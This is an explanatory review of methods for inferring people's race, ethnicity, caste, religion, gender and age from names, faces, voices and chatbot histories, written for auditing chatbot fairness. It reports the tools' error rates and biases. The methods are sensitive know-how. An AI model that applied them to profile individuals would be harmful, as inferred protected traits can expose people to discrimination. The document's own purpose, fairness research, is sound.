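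Several free programs implement or replace these formulas. The R package *wru* calculates BISG and can add first, middle and last names from the voter files of six Southern states. Other programs learn from the letters in a name, so they can label names that aren't on any list. *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (Sood and Laohaprapanon, 2018) introduced *ethnicolr*, which splits a name into overlapping pairs of letters ("Smith" becomes Sm, mi, it, th) and uses a neural network to predict race from the sequence. Sood and Laohaprapanon trained it on about 13 million Florida voters. It identified 21% of Black voters from surnames alone and 43% from full names.

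*Predicting Ethnicity from Names with rethnicity* (Xie, 2021) also used Florida voters, but trained its model on equal numbers from each combination of race and gender so that it would not classify too many people as white because white voters were more numerous. Li trained *pyethnicity* on voter files from all 50 states and combined it with BISG and BIFSG. Only about 16% of its 158 million training labels were self-reported. The rest came from a data vendor's ethnicity field, and any errors in that field would carry over into the model.

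The table shows how four methods performed on Li's sample of borrowers.

| Method | Information used | Source of name data | Recall, Black | Precision, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | Surname, ZIP code area | 2010 census | 68% | 69% |
| *ethnicolr* | Letters of full name | Florida voters | 47% | 67% |
| *rethnicity* | Letters of full name | Florida voters, in equal groups | 76% | 39% |
| *pyethnicity*, combined version | Full name, ZIP code area | Mainly voters in all states and the census | 81% | 71% |

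The racial mix of the training sample matters as much as the population it came from. Black people made up 13% of this sample. The recall and precision figures imply that *ethnicolr* would estimate their share at about 9% and *rethnicity* at about 26%. Both programs were trained on Florida voters, but *rethnicity* used a sample with equal numbers of Black and white people, so it labelled many white people with ambiguous names as Black. Switching packages could more than double or halve a developer's estimate of its share of Black users.

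General-purpose language models can also infer race and ethnicity from names and locations without special training. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six of them on 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Given full names and counties, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 83.8% of the Florida voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. Gemini's accuracy fell by one percentage point without the county and by almost eight without first names. These results are promising for a chatbot developer who has full account names but only vague locations.

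The comparison favours the language model. BISG did not use the first names, and it was at a disadvantage because the groups were equal in size, whereas it assumes real population proportions. But Gemini's lead probably isn't only due to the test's design. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash outperformed a version of BISG with additional name data in four states. A more serious drawback for audits is that the prompts asked for a single label, so an auditor would get no group probabilities.

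### When surname and place are linked

BISG's independence assumption often fails because relatives and people with the same national origin tend to live near each other. Greengard and Gelman give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common. Across the river in Manhattan, an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. BISG treats all Asian Americans as one group, so it cannot use this difference.

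To find out how much the assumption matters, they calculated BISG's inputs from Florida's voter file and applied the method to the same voters. Because the inputs were exact, any error had to come from the assumption. BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties, and by at least a quarter in 40%.

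Their remedy, called raking, repeatedly adjusts the estimates until they match the known number of voters with each surname in each county and the known number of voters of each race in the state. In a separate test on Florida's 2020 voters, this cut the average error from 10% to 4%. A chatbot developer could easily count its users' surnames by area, but it would need to survey its users to get the totals by race.

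Surnames can also mislead when a woman takes the name of a husband of another race, because her surname is then evidence of his race and not hers. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared BIFSG's labels with voters' self-reports in six Southern states. The method labelled 65% of Asian men correctly but only 55% of Asian women. It was correct for 86% of Hispanic men and 79% of Hispanic women.

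North Carolina's old voter files allowed a more direct test because they showed women's earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women who lived with a man of another race and shared his surname, BIFSG correctly classified 11% using their current surname and 51% using their earlier one. For Asian women, accuracy rose from 14% to 40%. These women also differed politically from other women of their race, so misclassifying them could change the group's measured average. The same could happen in a chatbot audit if they asked about different things than other women of their race. The risk is greatest for audits that compare combinations of race and gender, such as Asian women with Asian men.

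### Errors in wealthy neighbourhoods

In the worked example, a person with an ambiguous surname has a 63% probability of being Black if they live in a neighbourhood where Black people are four times as likely as others to live. The probability falls to about 10% in a neighbourhood where Black people are a quarter as likely as others to live. If a Black person with that surname moved from the first neighbourhood to the second, the developer would change their recorded race from Black to white.

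Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, showed that this happens systematically. They ran *wru* on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, using each voter's surname, party and census tract, a small area used for census statistics. They gave each voter the most probable label and compared it with the race the voter had reported. The overall error rate was about 15% in both states, but much higher for minorities.

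| Self-report | Mislabelled in Florida | Mislabelled in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 7% |
| Black | 34% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 24% |
| Asian | 48% | 34% |

They then sorted the voters by the median income of their census tract. For Black voters, the error rate was around 50% in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and close to 100% in the richest tracts. Errors for Hispanic voters also rose with income, though less steeply. Errors for white voters, by contrast, were most common in the poorest tracts. Asian voters had high error rates at every income level. Most of the mislabelled minority voters in rich areas had been labelled white. The researchers found similar bias by education, home ownership, voting and campaign donations.

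The errors distorted conclusions about Black voters as a group. In North Carolina, BISG put Black turnout in 2016 at 39%, compared with 59% based on self-reports. It also underestimated the median income of Black voters' neighbourhoods by 15%.

Dasanaike and Imai argue that much of this income pattern comes from how BISG handles rare surnames. For voters with unlisted surnames, who made up 12% of their sample, they replaced the national racial mix with predictions based on full names, and errors then depended much less on neighbourhood income. However, Argyle and Barber attribute the pattern mainly to common surnames that Black and white people share, and better predictions for rare surnames cannot fix the errors these cause. Full names also improved predictions for voters with listed surnames, but only modestly.

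The error rates measured on voters could therefore be too low for a chatbot whose users are richer or better educated than the population. Suppose BISG mislabels 30% of Black people in poorer areas and 80% in richer ones. If 20% of Black residents live in the richer areas, BISG mislabels 40% of Black residents overall. If half of the chatbot's Black users live in the richer areas, BISG mislabels 55% of those users.

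The Black users it labels correctly would also be unrepresentative. In this example, 78% of them would come from poorer areas, compared with half of all Black users. An auditor would mostly compare Black users from poorer areas with a "white" group that included many Black professionals. If people in richer areas write longer prompts or ask more about work, the auditor could mistake an income difference for a racial one, or miss a real racial difference.

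Argyle and Barber reduced the problem by feeding BISG's probabilities into a second model, along with age, sex, party, donation history and neighbourhood characteristics. They trained this model on Florida voters' self-reported race. In North Carolina, the model cut the error rate for Black voters from 34% to 27% and raised estimated Black turnout to 56%. To train such a model, a chatbot developer would have to ask some of its own users their race, and would lack most of the political data.

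### Outside the United States

BISG is rarely available outside the United States because few countries publish the racial or ethnic breakdown of surnames. Some don't collect the data. France prohibits collecting it, as Dasanaike notes in the language-model study, and Turkey avoids collecting it because it is politically sensitive.

American tools also sort people into American racial and ethnic categories, which Kozlowski and colleagues describe as valid only in the US. Even a perfect American classifier would label almost all of a chatbot's Nigerian users Black, so it would not help an auditor learn whether the chatbot served Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba speakers equally well. The categories can be too broad in the US too. Lockhart and colleagues found that the best tool for inferring race mislabelled most Filipino and Middle Eastern scholars.

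*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a surname table. A researcher or a language model lists typical surnames for each group. The program uses the lists to sort similar names into clusters, then compares where each cluster is common with where each group lives. If a cluster is more common in districts with a larger Druze share of the population, the program infers that Druze people often have those names. The paper reports accurate probabilities for religious sects in Lebanon, where the voter registry records each person's sect. The method still requires either data on where the groups live or lists with almost no names in common. Approximate locations for chatbot users would weaken it just as they weaken BISG.

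How much a name reveals depends on the trait and the place. In Dasanaike's test of language models on Lebanese voters, Gemini 3 Flash identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12% of Roman Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians.

In India, names are a good guide to whether someone is Muslim. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, trained models on a survey of more than 115,000 rural households. Muslim names in South Asia come mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, so they contain more of the letters F, Q and Z than names with Sanskrit roots. Using one name per person, the best model identified 93% of Muslims, with 95% precision. It identified only 64% of Christians, partly because converts often keep their original names, and 42% of Jains. Adding the name of a parent or spouse improved the results, but a chatbot account rarely includes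 one.

Caste is harder to infer. Dasanaike asked Gemini 3 Flash to sort people into four official caste categories, using equal numbers from each. It was right for 74% of landowners in the state of Bihar and 57% of village council heads in Rajasthan. It correctly identified 97% of people from Scheduled Castes, the official category for Dalit communities, in Bihar, where surnames such as Paswan indicate caste, but 48% in Rajasthan. The model also correctly sorted 129 of 130 members of parliament into Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because the model had only two options and its training text probably mentioned many of these politicians.

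To infer caste from an Indian name, a program first has to find the part that indicates it. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (2022) notes that many names don't divide into first, middle and last. For instance, the former president Avul Pakir Jainulabdeen Abdul Kalam's first name was Abdul, and his full name included his ancestors' names. Depending on the region, the last word may be a village, a father's name or an alias, so *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) had several models vote on which part was most likely to indicate caste. A chatbot sign-up form that asks for a first and last name may leave that part out.

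In Brazil, Black, mixed-race and white people widely share Portuguese surnames, so even a complete surname table would probably reveal little about race. European names can suggest where a family came from, but not very reliably. Sood and Laohaprapanon trained a second version of *ethnicolr* on the names of people with Wikipedia pages, and it correctly labelled 89% of British names, 58% of French names and 41% of Germanic ones. Its categories describe the origins of names, which may differ from how people identify. An auditor in France would have no official ethnic statistics to check such labels against.

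## Inferring age, gender and race from profile pictures

Researchers can infer little about a user's age from a name, and nothing about a user who signs up under a nickname. A portrait gives clues to gender, race and age, whatever language the person writes in. In the mid-2010s, several research teams therefore sent Twitter profile pictures to Face++, a commercial face-analysis service from China. They soon found that most accounts had no usable portrait. For the rest, the labels described how the person in the picture looked, which may differ from how the account holder identifies.

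### From picture to label

A program first downloads each account's picture and drops accounts that still show the default image. Detection software then searches each picture for faces. The program keeps only pictures with exactly one face, because when there are several it is unclear which person owns the account. A classifier then estimates the traits of that face. One classifier, Face++, returned "male" or "female", one of three races (Asian, Black or white), and an age with a margin of error. It had no Hispanic category, so it put every Hispanic user into one of those three.

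Each step in inferring demographics from profile pictures removes accounts, and Jung, An and colleagues (2017) published the clearest counts in *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*. They collected the pictures of 10,309 Twitter users who had replied to or shared a media company's posts.

| Step | Accounts left | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures collected | 10,309 | 100% |
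| Face++ finds at least one face | 3,566 | 35% |
| Face++ finds exactly one face | 3,177 | 31% |
| Picture plausibly shows the account holder | about 2,700 | about 26% |

The last row is an estimate. The researchers looked at 2,402 of the single-face pictures and judged that 2,039 could show the account holder. That is 85%, although the paper gives 80%. Of the rest, 180 showed several people, 121 showed characters such as Superman, and 62 were mostly celebrities and memes.

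Face++ also missed many real users. Of 2,488 checked pictures in which it found no face, 688 probably showed the account holder, often half-hidden, in sunglasses or from behind. If the unchecked pictures were similar, Face++ failed to find a face for about four in ten of the users who had posted a picture of themselves.

Other teams lost a similar share of accounts. Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto (2017), in *White, Man, and Highly Followed*, started with 6.29 million American accounts and ended with 1.67 million (27%). Most of the lost accounts had no picture or had changed it in the months between the collection of tweets and pictures. An and Weber (2016), in *#greysanatomy vs. #yankees*, got a face for 49% of 767,300 active accounts in New York. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018) reports that only 47% of users on Gab, a smaller social network, had a link to a profile picture.

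### Who is left

Losing three-quarters of the accounts is a problem mainly because the rest are not a random sample, since people choose whether to show their faces. As with first names, the estimate is biased if one group is excluded more often than another. For example, if Messias and colleagues got a usable face for 28% of women and 25% of men, an evenly divided user base would appear to be 53% women, which is the share they reported.

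Reis, Kwak and colleagues (2017), in *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere*, discarded about 70% of their users, mostly for lack of a recognisable face. They called the remaining data "still representative" and noted that they reported only statistically significant results. But significance tests deal with chance, and even a large sample can be badly skewed. Their main finding was that white men shared more news than their proportion of users would predict. Part of that difference could arise if many men who share news use Twitter for work and so are more likely than other men to post a portrait.

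Labelling errors can distort the mix further. Chakraborty and colleagues, who used the same 1.67 million users as Messias and colleagues, estimated that 18.3% of American Twitter users were Asian, compared with 4.8% of the population, and concluded that Asian people were far more common on Twitter. Face++ would also produce the 18.3% if only 5% of the users were Asian and it recognised all of them but mislabelled 14% of everyone else as Asian. When the researchers compared Face++ with the majority view of three volunteers on 100 pictures, its race label was wrong for 21%.

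### Errors in the commercial tools

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) provides the best-known evidence on face classifiers. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' gender classifiers on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The table shows the share of each group that each classifier mislabelled.

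| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these error rates as one minus precision, but they match its overall accuracy figures only if they are one minus recall, as the table assumes.)

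Almost all of these errors by Face++ label women as men. Given 100 darker-skinned women and 100 darker-skinned men, it would label about 66 of the 200 as women, or 33%. For an equal mix of lighter-skinned women and men, it would label 47% as women. An analyst comparing Black and white users would therefore see a shortage of Black women caused by the software's errors.

*Gender Shades* repeats the test on the South African members alone to check whether poor photographs from some of the African parliaments explain the result. The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, and included many people with light skin and many with dark skin. The errors for darker-skinned women hardly changed, and every mistake Microsoft's classifier made on these portraits was about a darker-skinned woman.

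*Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018) compared the tools on more than 53,000 pictures, nearly all from a collection of film and Wikipedia portraits. To be correct on age, a tool had to choose the right band, such as 25 to 34.

| Tool | Gender, all pictures | Gender, Twitter pictures | Age band, all pictures | Age band, Twitter pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
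| Face++ | 92% | 93% | 34% | 41% |
| IBM | 70% | 78% | 37% | 36% |
| Amazon | 95% | 98% | 30% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 97% | 99% | 45% | 66% |

Only Face++ offered race labels. They were correct for 93 of 100 celebrities in clear portraits and for 79% of the ordinary Twitter pictures that Chakraborty and colleagues checked.

The Twitter columns make the tools look better than they are, because the test left out pictures that people found hard to read. The researchers had asked three crowd workers to judge each of 1,000 random profile pictures, and kept only those on which all three agreed, which came to 592 for gender and 165 for age.

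An and Weber came closer to a test against self-reports by searching Twitter biographies for words such as "mom" and "husband". Face++ gave the matching gender for 82% of the women and 86% of the men. Its age estimate was within 11 years for 75% of users who stated an age. The lower gender figures are probably more realistic because this test also counts pictures of the user's child or partner as errors.

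Some papers overstate how well Face++ did when it was checked. Chakraborty and colleagues found that their volunteers agreed with each other perfectly about gender, and that Face++ agreed with the volunteers on 88% of the pictures. Messias and colleagues and the Gab study both cite the volunteers' perfect agreement as evidence that Face++ works, but it shows only that people judged gender from the pictures in the same way.

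### General-purpose vision models

Developers no longer need a specialised tool, because many chatbots can describe a face. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models on two collections of video recordings, with 120 images per group. Gemini labelled gender correctly for about 97% of people in both collections. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 95% on one and 49% on the other, which is no better than chance. A good result on one set of pictures may therefore not carry over to another.

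Age remains difficult to infer. Gemini's guess was within five years of the person's age for 54% of people in one collection and 63% in the other. Among people over 70, the open models came that close for only 8% to 32%, usually because they guessed too young. An auditor who relied on such labels would find few older users and would attribute most of their conversations to younger people.

The skin-tone results show that an average can hide complete failure on some skin types. Elobaid used the same six-point scale as *Gender Shades* and counted answers one point off as correct. On one collection, Alibaba's Qwen model answered "type 3" for almost everyone, so it scored 100% on types 2, 3 and 4 and 0% on the rest. Its overall accuracy was 50%, compared with 88% for Gemini. Elobaid doesn't break gender accuracy down by skin tone, so the study can't show whether darker-skinned women still account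 for most of the errors.

A more accurate model can also perform less evenly across groups. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from inferring the person's group. On one benchmark, the most accurate model also had the largest differences between ethnic groups. *VLAgeBench* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision on age, lists demographic fairness among the unsolved problems.

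### Adding text and a picture to a name

In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much a picture adds to other clues. They chose 263 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and gave OpenAI's models five increasingly complete versions of each profile. The possible answers were two genders, five racial or ethnic categories and six age groups, plus "unknown".

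| Information given to the model | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Age group | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 94% | 69% | 35% | 23% |
| Names and profile description | 94% | 72% | 44% | 30% |
| The same plus one tweet | 95% | 77% | 51% | 40% |
| The same plus two more tweets | 97% | 80% | 52% | 41% |
| The same plus profile picture | 98% | 85% | 58% | 49% |

Text accounted for most of the improvement in race and age. The average age error fell from 10 years with names alone to 6.9 with text and 5.5 with the picture. The models also did better than M3, an older tool for the same task. Even with all the inputs, they got age, gender or race wrong for half the users. An audit of young Black women, for example, needs all three labels to be right.

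Accuracy on ordinary accounts is probably lower than these figures. To find people whose ages they could establish, the researchers searched for posts such as "turning 25". They kept only users whose gender and race were also clear, and replaced the rest. The 85% accuracy for race therefore describes users whose race was already clear from their profiles. On the Twitter accounts that Jung and colleagues collected in 2017, fewer than a third of pictures contained a single detectable face.

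The reference labels are also partly based on the same evidence the model uses. Annotators decided race mainly from users' selfies, supported by statements such as "Latina mom", and the model was also given the profile picture. Its score for race therefore partly measures agreement with the annotators' judgments of faces. The 94% score for gender from names alone has the same problem, because annotators used first names as evidence of gender. The age labels rest mostly on what users wrote about their birthdays, and the researchers removed those posts before testing. The test for age is therefore the most independent of the three, and age has the lowest accuracy.

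It is also unclear how much the picture itself contributes, because Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 for the first four rows but GPT-4o for the last. They could not send images to GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. The five-point rise for race therefore combines the effects of adding the picture and changing models. The margin of error is about four points either way with 263 profiles, or six if the researchers labelled only 120, the number given elsewhere in the paper. Only 28 users were Asian, far too few for a reliable error rate for that group.

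### Apparent and self-reported identity

A face classifier estimates apparent identity, meaning the group that an observer would assign to the person. *Gender Shades* states that its labels record whether people perceived each politician as a woman or a man, judging by name, title and appearance. Even a classifier that matched observers perfectly would sometimes disagree with how people identify themselves. For example, a woman who identifies as Black may look white to most observers, and a nonbinary person may look like a man. None of the studies above checked race labels against self-reports collected independently of the pictures, so the size of this disagreement among social-media users is unknown.

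Apparent identity is the right thing to measure when the suspected unfairness depends on how someone looks. Airbnb has studied perceived race for this reason, and Messias and colleagues cite evidence that some Uber and Lyft drivers discriminated by a traveller's perceived race. A chatbot could discriminate in the same way when a request includes a portrait, such as a question about which photograph to put on a CV. To test whether the chatbot gives colder or less useful answers when the person looks Black, an auditor should group the portraits by how the people in them look.

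The measured gap in refusal rates depends on whether users are grouped by apparent or self-reported race. Suppose 1,000 users who identify as Black send a chatbot their portraits, and 800 of them look Black to observers. The chatbot refuses 10% of requests from people who look Black and 5% from everyone else. Grouping by appearance shows how the chatbot reacts to faces, and the gap is 5 percentage points. Grouping by self-report shows how Black users fare. Their refusal rate is 9%, so the gap is 4 points if no other users look Black.

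In a text-only conversation, the chatbot doesn't see the user's face, so any difference in how it responds to different groups must come from something else, such as what people ask about or how they write. A profile picture could then serve only as a proxy for self-reported identity, and an auditor would need self-reports to know how good a proxy it was.

### Pictures and voices in chatbot records

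Most chatbot accounts have no public portrait, and a developer can't use the Twitter studies to estimate how many usable ones to expect. People choose pictures to suit the audience. In *Wearing Many (Social) Hats*, Zhong, Chang and colleagues (2017) compared profiles from the same pool of people on different networks. About 90% of LinkedIn pictures showed one person, compared with under 60% on Facebook and Instagram. A chatbot account has almost no audience, so its owner has little reason to add a portrait.

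Pictures that users upload during conversations are more plentiful than profile pictures but are worse evidence of the user's age, gender or race, because people send screenshots, homework and photographs of relatives. Keeping only pictures with a single face removes group photographs, but not a mother's picture of a rash on her son's face. Suppose 60% of users who upload a single portrait show themselves, and the rest show someone else, who is of the other gender half the time. Even a classifier that always identified the pictured person's gender correctly would give 20% of these users the wrong gender.

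Labelling users by the faces they upload can create a gap between the measured refusal rates of men and women. If some men upload photographs of women and ask for sexualised edits, the chatbot will refuse many of these requests, and the labelling program will record them as refusals of women.

AI-generated profile pictures add people who don't exist to demographic estimates. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used FairFace, a widely used face classifier, to label AI-generated portraits and found that its gender labels almost always matched the gender requested in the prompt. This is useful for studying image generators, but it means that a classifier's confidence can't be used to identify invented faces in chatbot records.

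Voice conversations raise the same problems. In Elobaid's tests, Gemini identified speakers' gender almost perfectly in one set of recordings. In a second set, with clips of 1 to 15 seconds, it was right for 80% of women and 90% of men. Phi-4 labelled 88% of the men in the first set as women. In the second set, it mislabelled 67% of the men as women and gave no valid answer for almost all the other men. Elobaid does not report whether the speakers had stated their own age and gender.

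Age estimates from voice were poor enough to reverse an audit's conclusions about the mix of users' ages. Each test had equal numbers of speakers in four age groups, so a correct program would put 25% in each. Gemini put 56% of speakers in the first test between 18 and 29. In the second, it put 69% between 30 and 39 and wasn't within five years of the correct age for any speaker over 50. An audit could show a large shift in users' ages when a developer had changed only the length or quality of its recordings.

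An auditor of ordinary chatbot records should therefore not use faces or voices to assign users to groups. Faces and voices are better suited to controlled tests of how a chatbot handles images and speech, in which the auditor chooses the portraits or recordings and knows how observers perceive them. If a developer labels users from portraits, it should publish how many users it loses at each step and check the labels against self-reports. It can also compare refusal rates for users with and without a usable portrait, since it has those outcomes for everyone. A large difference would show that users with portraits don't represent the rest well. A small difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the gap in refusal rates between women and men could still differ between the two sets.

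## Inferring demographics from conversations and account activity

Most chatbot accounts have no portrait and some have no usable name, but nearly all contain messages from the user. A developer could try to infer gender, age or ethnicity from those messages. Social-media researchers did this by counting words. Today a developer can also give a whole chat history to a language model and ask it to infer the writer's demographics. Both methods work best on people whose subjects and style match what others expect of their group, but an auditor also needs correct labels for people who don't fit those expectations.

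### What text reveals

The best evidence of a user's demographics is a direct statement such as "I'm a 25-year-old woman", but few messages contain one. Among the 1.24 million ChatGPT messages that Zaman and Garimella collected, a program classed only about 6,300 as disclosing the user's age, and even fewer as disclosing gender. Both counts are probably too low, because the program put each message in a single category, and a single mother's request for career advice might be classed as work. First-person statements also don't always describe the user. One volunteer claimed to be a bird, a fruit and a person in a riddle, and users also paste in other people's emails and ask for stories in the first person.

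Topics are a weaker clue, but nearly every message has a topic. A question about a school-leaving exam suggests a teenager, though a parent or teacher may have asked it.

Writing style, as distinct from subject matter, can hint at a person's gender and age. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, summarise earlier findings that women used more pronouns, emoticons and emotion words, while men used more numbers, links and technology words. Younger people stretched words ("hiiii") and used more capitals and slang. These are differences between averages, and they may be smaller in prompts than in tweets, because people who send emoticons to friends may not send them to a chatbot.

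Language and dialect mostly reveal where someone comes from. Portuguese suggests Brazil or Portugal, and a price in naira suggests Nigeria. Dialect can also hint at ethnicity. In African American English, for example, "she be working" means she works regularly. But many Black Americans don't write that way to a chatbot, so a program that relied on dialect would identify only some Black users and probably count the rest as white.

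### Counting words

In the older method, researchers collect accounts whose owners' gender or age they know, then train a program to predict that trait from the words the owners use. Cesare and colleagues found that 75 of the 91 studies they reviewed trained a program on labelled accounts, and that nearly all the studies on age relied on text.

The gender classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used works by addition. Each word has a weight, which can be positive if the word is more common among women and negative if it is more common among men. The program adds up the weights of the words a person has used and converts the total, *s*, into a probability:

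P(woman) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

With made-up weights, a program might add 1.5 to a woman's total for typing hearts, add 0.3 for "lol" and subtract 0.8 for "server". Her total would be 1.0, which gives a 73% probability of being a woman. If she never typed hearts, her total would be −0.5 and the probability 38%, so the program would label her a man.

Researchers often summarise such results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for one group:

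F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. In the studies that Cesare and colleagues reviewed, it averaged 0.84 for gender, 0.91 for age when there were two age groups, and 0.71 for age when there were four. Programs that inferred race or ethnicity from text alone averaged only 0.51, compared with 0.73 for those that also used profiles or lists of friends. Chatbot developers usually don't have lists of their users' friends.

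### Users who are easy to label

Published scores also depend on which accounts the researchers managed to label. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) showed how much this matters for political orientation, but the lesson applies to any trait. Earlier papers had reported accuracy above 90%, mostly on politicians and on people who named their party in their profile. Cohen and Ruths trained and tested a standard classifier separately on each of three sets of American users. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of Republicans and Democrats in each set.

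| Users | Number | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| People who state their politics in their profile | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| People who discuss politics without stating theirs | 262 | 68% | 60% |

For ordinary users, the classifier was only eight points better than calling everyone a Democrat. Even these users were easier to classify than average. The researchers could label only about 3% of the 10,000 ordinary accounts they started with, since most people never tweeted about politics.

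Republican and Democratic politicians used fairly distinct vocabularies, but ordinary supporters of the two parties wrote about much the same things. The words that identified a politician's party were also of little use for identifying an ordinary user's. Only 9% of the features that best separated the parties were the same for both groups.

A chatbot developer could easily repeat this mistake. The simplest way to find labelled examples is to search the logs for phrases such as "as a mother of three". A classifier trained and tested on those users might score well, but the developer would learn little about its accuracy for a woman who only asks about tax law.

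### People who don't write like their group

Even with a representative sample, some people's writing suggests the wrong group. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with an online game in which players saw 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch Twitter users and guessed the writer's gender and age. The researchers replaced the names in the tweets and collected about 210 guesses per user.

Individual players guessed gender correctly 71% of the time on average, and the word-counting classifier did so 69% of the time. The players' majority guess was right for 84% of users. The majority and the classifier were wrong about the same 21 people (10.5%). A 16-year-old boy wrote about sunshine and typed hearts, and 77% of players thought he was a girl. He mostly tweeted with female friends and may have picked up their style. Fewer than half the players correctly guessed the gender of a 40-year-old woman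 who joked about falling flat on her face at the same time as the Dutch cabinet.

Asking more people won't help when 200 agree on the wrong answer. Longer histories might help, since other teams had reached 87% or 88% accuracy on English tweets. The reference labels were also inferred, not self-reported. Annotators determined each person's sex and age from tweets and profiles on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn.

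Players slightly overestimated the ages of the youngest users and underestimated the ages of users from their late twenties onwards, with larger errors for older users. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people between 30 and 55 write in much the same standard way because their jobs require it, so a 50-year-old's tweets are hard to tell from a 35-year-old's.

### Giving the history to a language model

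A newer method uses a language model to infer demographics, and the model needs no training on labelled accounts. Zaman and Garimella tested this method on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers (456 from India, 206 from Nigeria, 205 from Brazil and 190 from Pakistan). They knew each volunteer's age, gender and country, and excluded anyone who had sent 10 messages or fewer.

The researchers wanted to know whether "anonymised" logs still reveal who wrote them. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to find messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed them. They then gave the same model the remaining messages and asked it to name the user's age bracket, gender and country, with two or three sentences of reasoning. They repeated this with the first 5% of each history, the first 10%, and so on up to the full history.

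An auditor would have no reason to discard users' direct statements about themselves, so a developer with its own logs might infer demographics somewhat more accurately than this study did. For country, however, the study may overstate how accurate inference can be. The paper's introduction describes removing place names, but its methods section describes using them only to study what people disclose. If they stayed in, a question about rents in Lagos would have revealed the user's country.

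The table compares Llama with two simpler methods using weighted F1, which averages the groups' F1 scores and gives larger groups more weight.

| Trait | Always naming the largest group | Word counts and writing style | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama was best at inferring country, the trait developers least need to infer because the IP address already gives an approximate location. On age, it barely beat the older method. The older method had an advantage, though, because the researchers trained it on other volunteers' histories and gave Llama no examples.

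The weighted score for gender hides the fact that Llama recognised half of the women but 89% of the men. Its F1 scores were 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men, and the weighted average is 0.76 because two-thirds of the volunteers were men. In the Dutch game, the majority verdict was wrong about 16 men and 16 women, so the errors cancelled out in the totals. Llama mistook 165 women for men but only 56 men for women, which would distort any estimate of the user mix based on its labels.

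### More text, same mistakes

The paper stresses how little of a user's history Llama needs to infer their demographics. For half of the volunteers whose gender it identified correctly and consistently, Llama needed no more than the first 5% of their messages. The same was true for country, but for age the median was 70%. These figures leave out everyone Llama got wrong, so they don't show how much extra text helps in general, whereas recall at different history lengths does.

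| Group | Volunteers | Recall, first quarter of history | Recall, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 46% | 50% |
| Men | 697 | 90% | 89% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 52% | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 57% | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 38% | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% | 0% |
| India | 456 | 85% | 95% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 66% | 75% |
| Brazil | 205 | 94% | 81% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 41% | 53% |

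Quadrupling the text raised recall for women by only four points and didn't improve it for people over 35. Given full histories, Llama placed none of the 59 volunteers aged 45 or over in the correct age group, though it had placed one correctly when given half the text. Developers therefore can't expect these errors to disappear as users' histories grow.

### Four stereotypes

To see where the errors came from, Zaman and Garimella read the reasoning Llama wrote for 600 of its guesses and found four recurring assumptions.

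Llama tended to associate technical subjects such as Linux and finance with men. It also associated technical skill with the West, and cited the expertise of some Nigerian and Pakistani professionals as a reason to place them in the United States or Britain. It took fluent English without local slang or currency as a sign that the user was American. It associated modern software and career tools with youth, so it placed a user over 45 who asked about 3D modelling in a younger age bracket.

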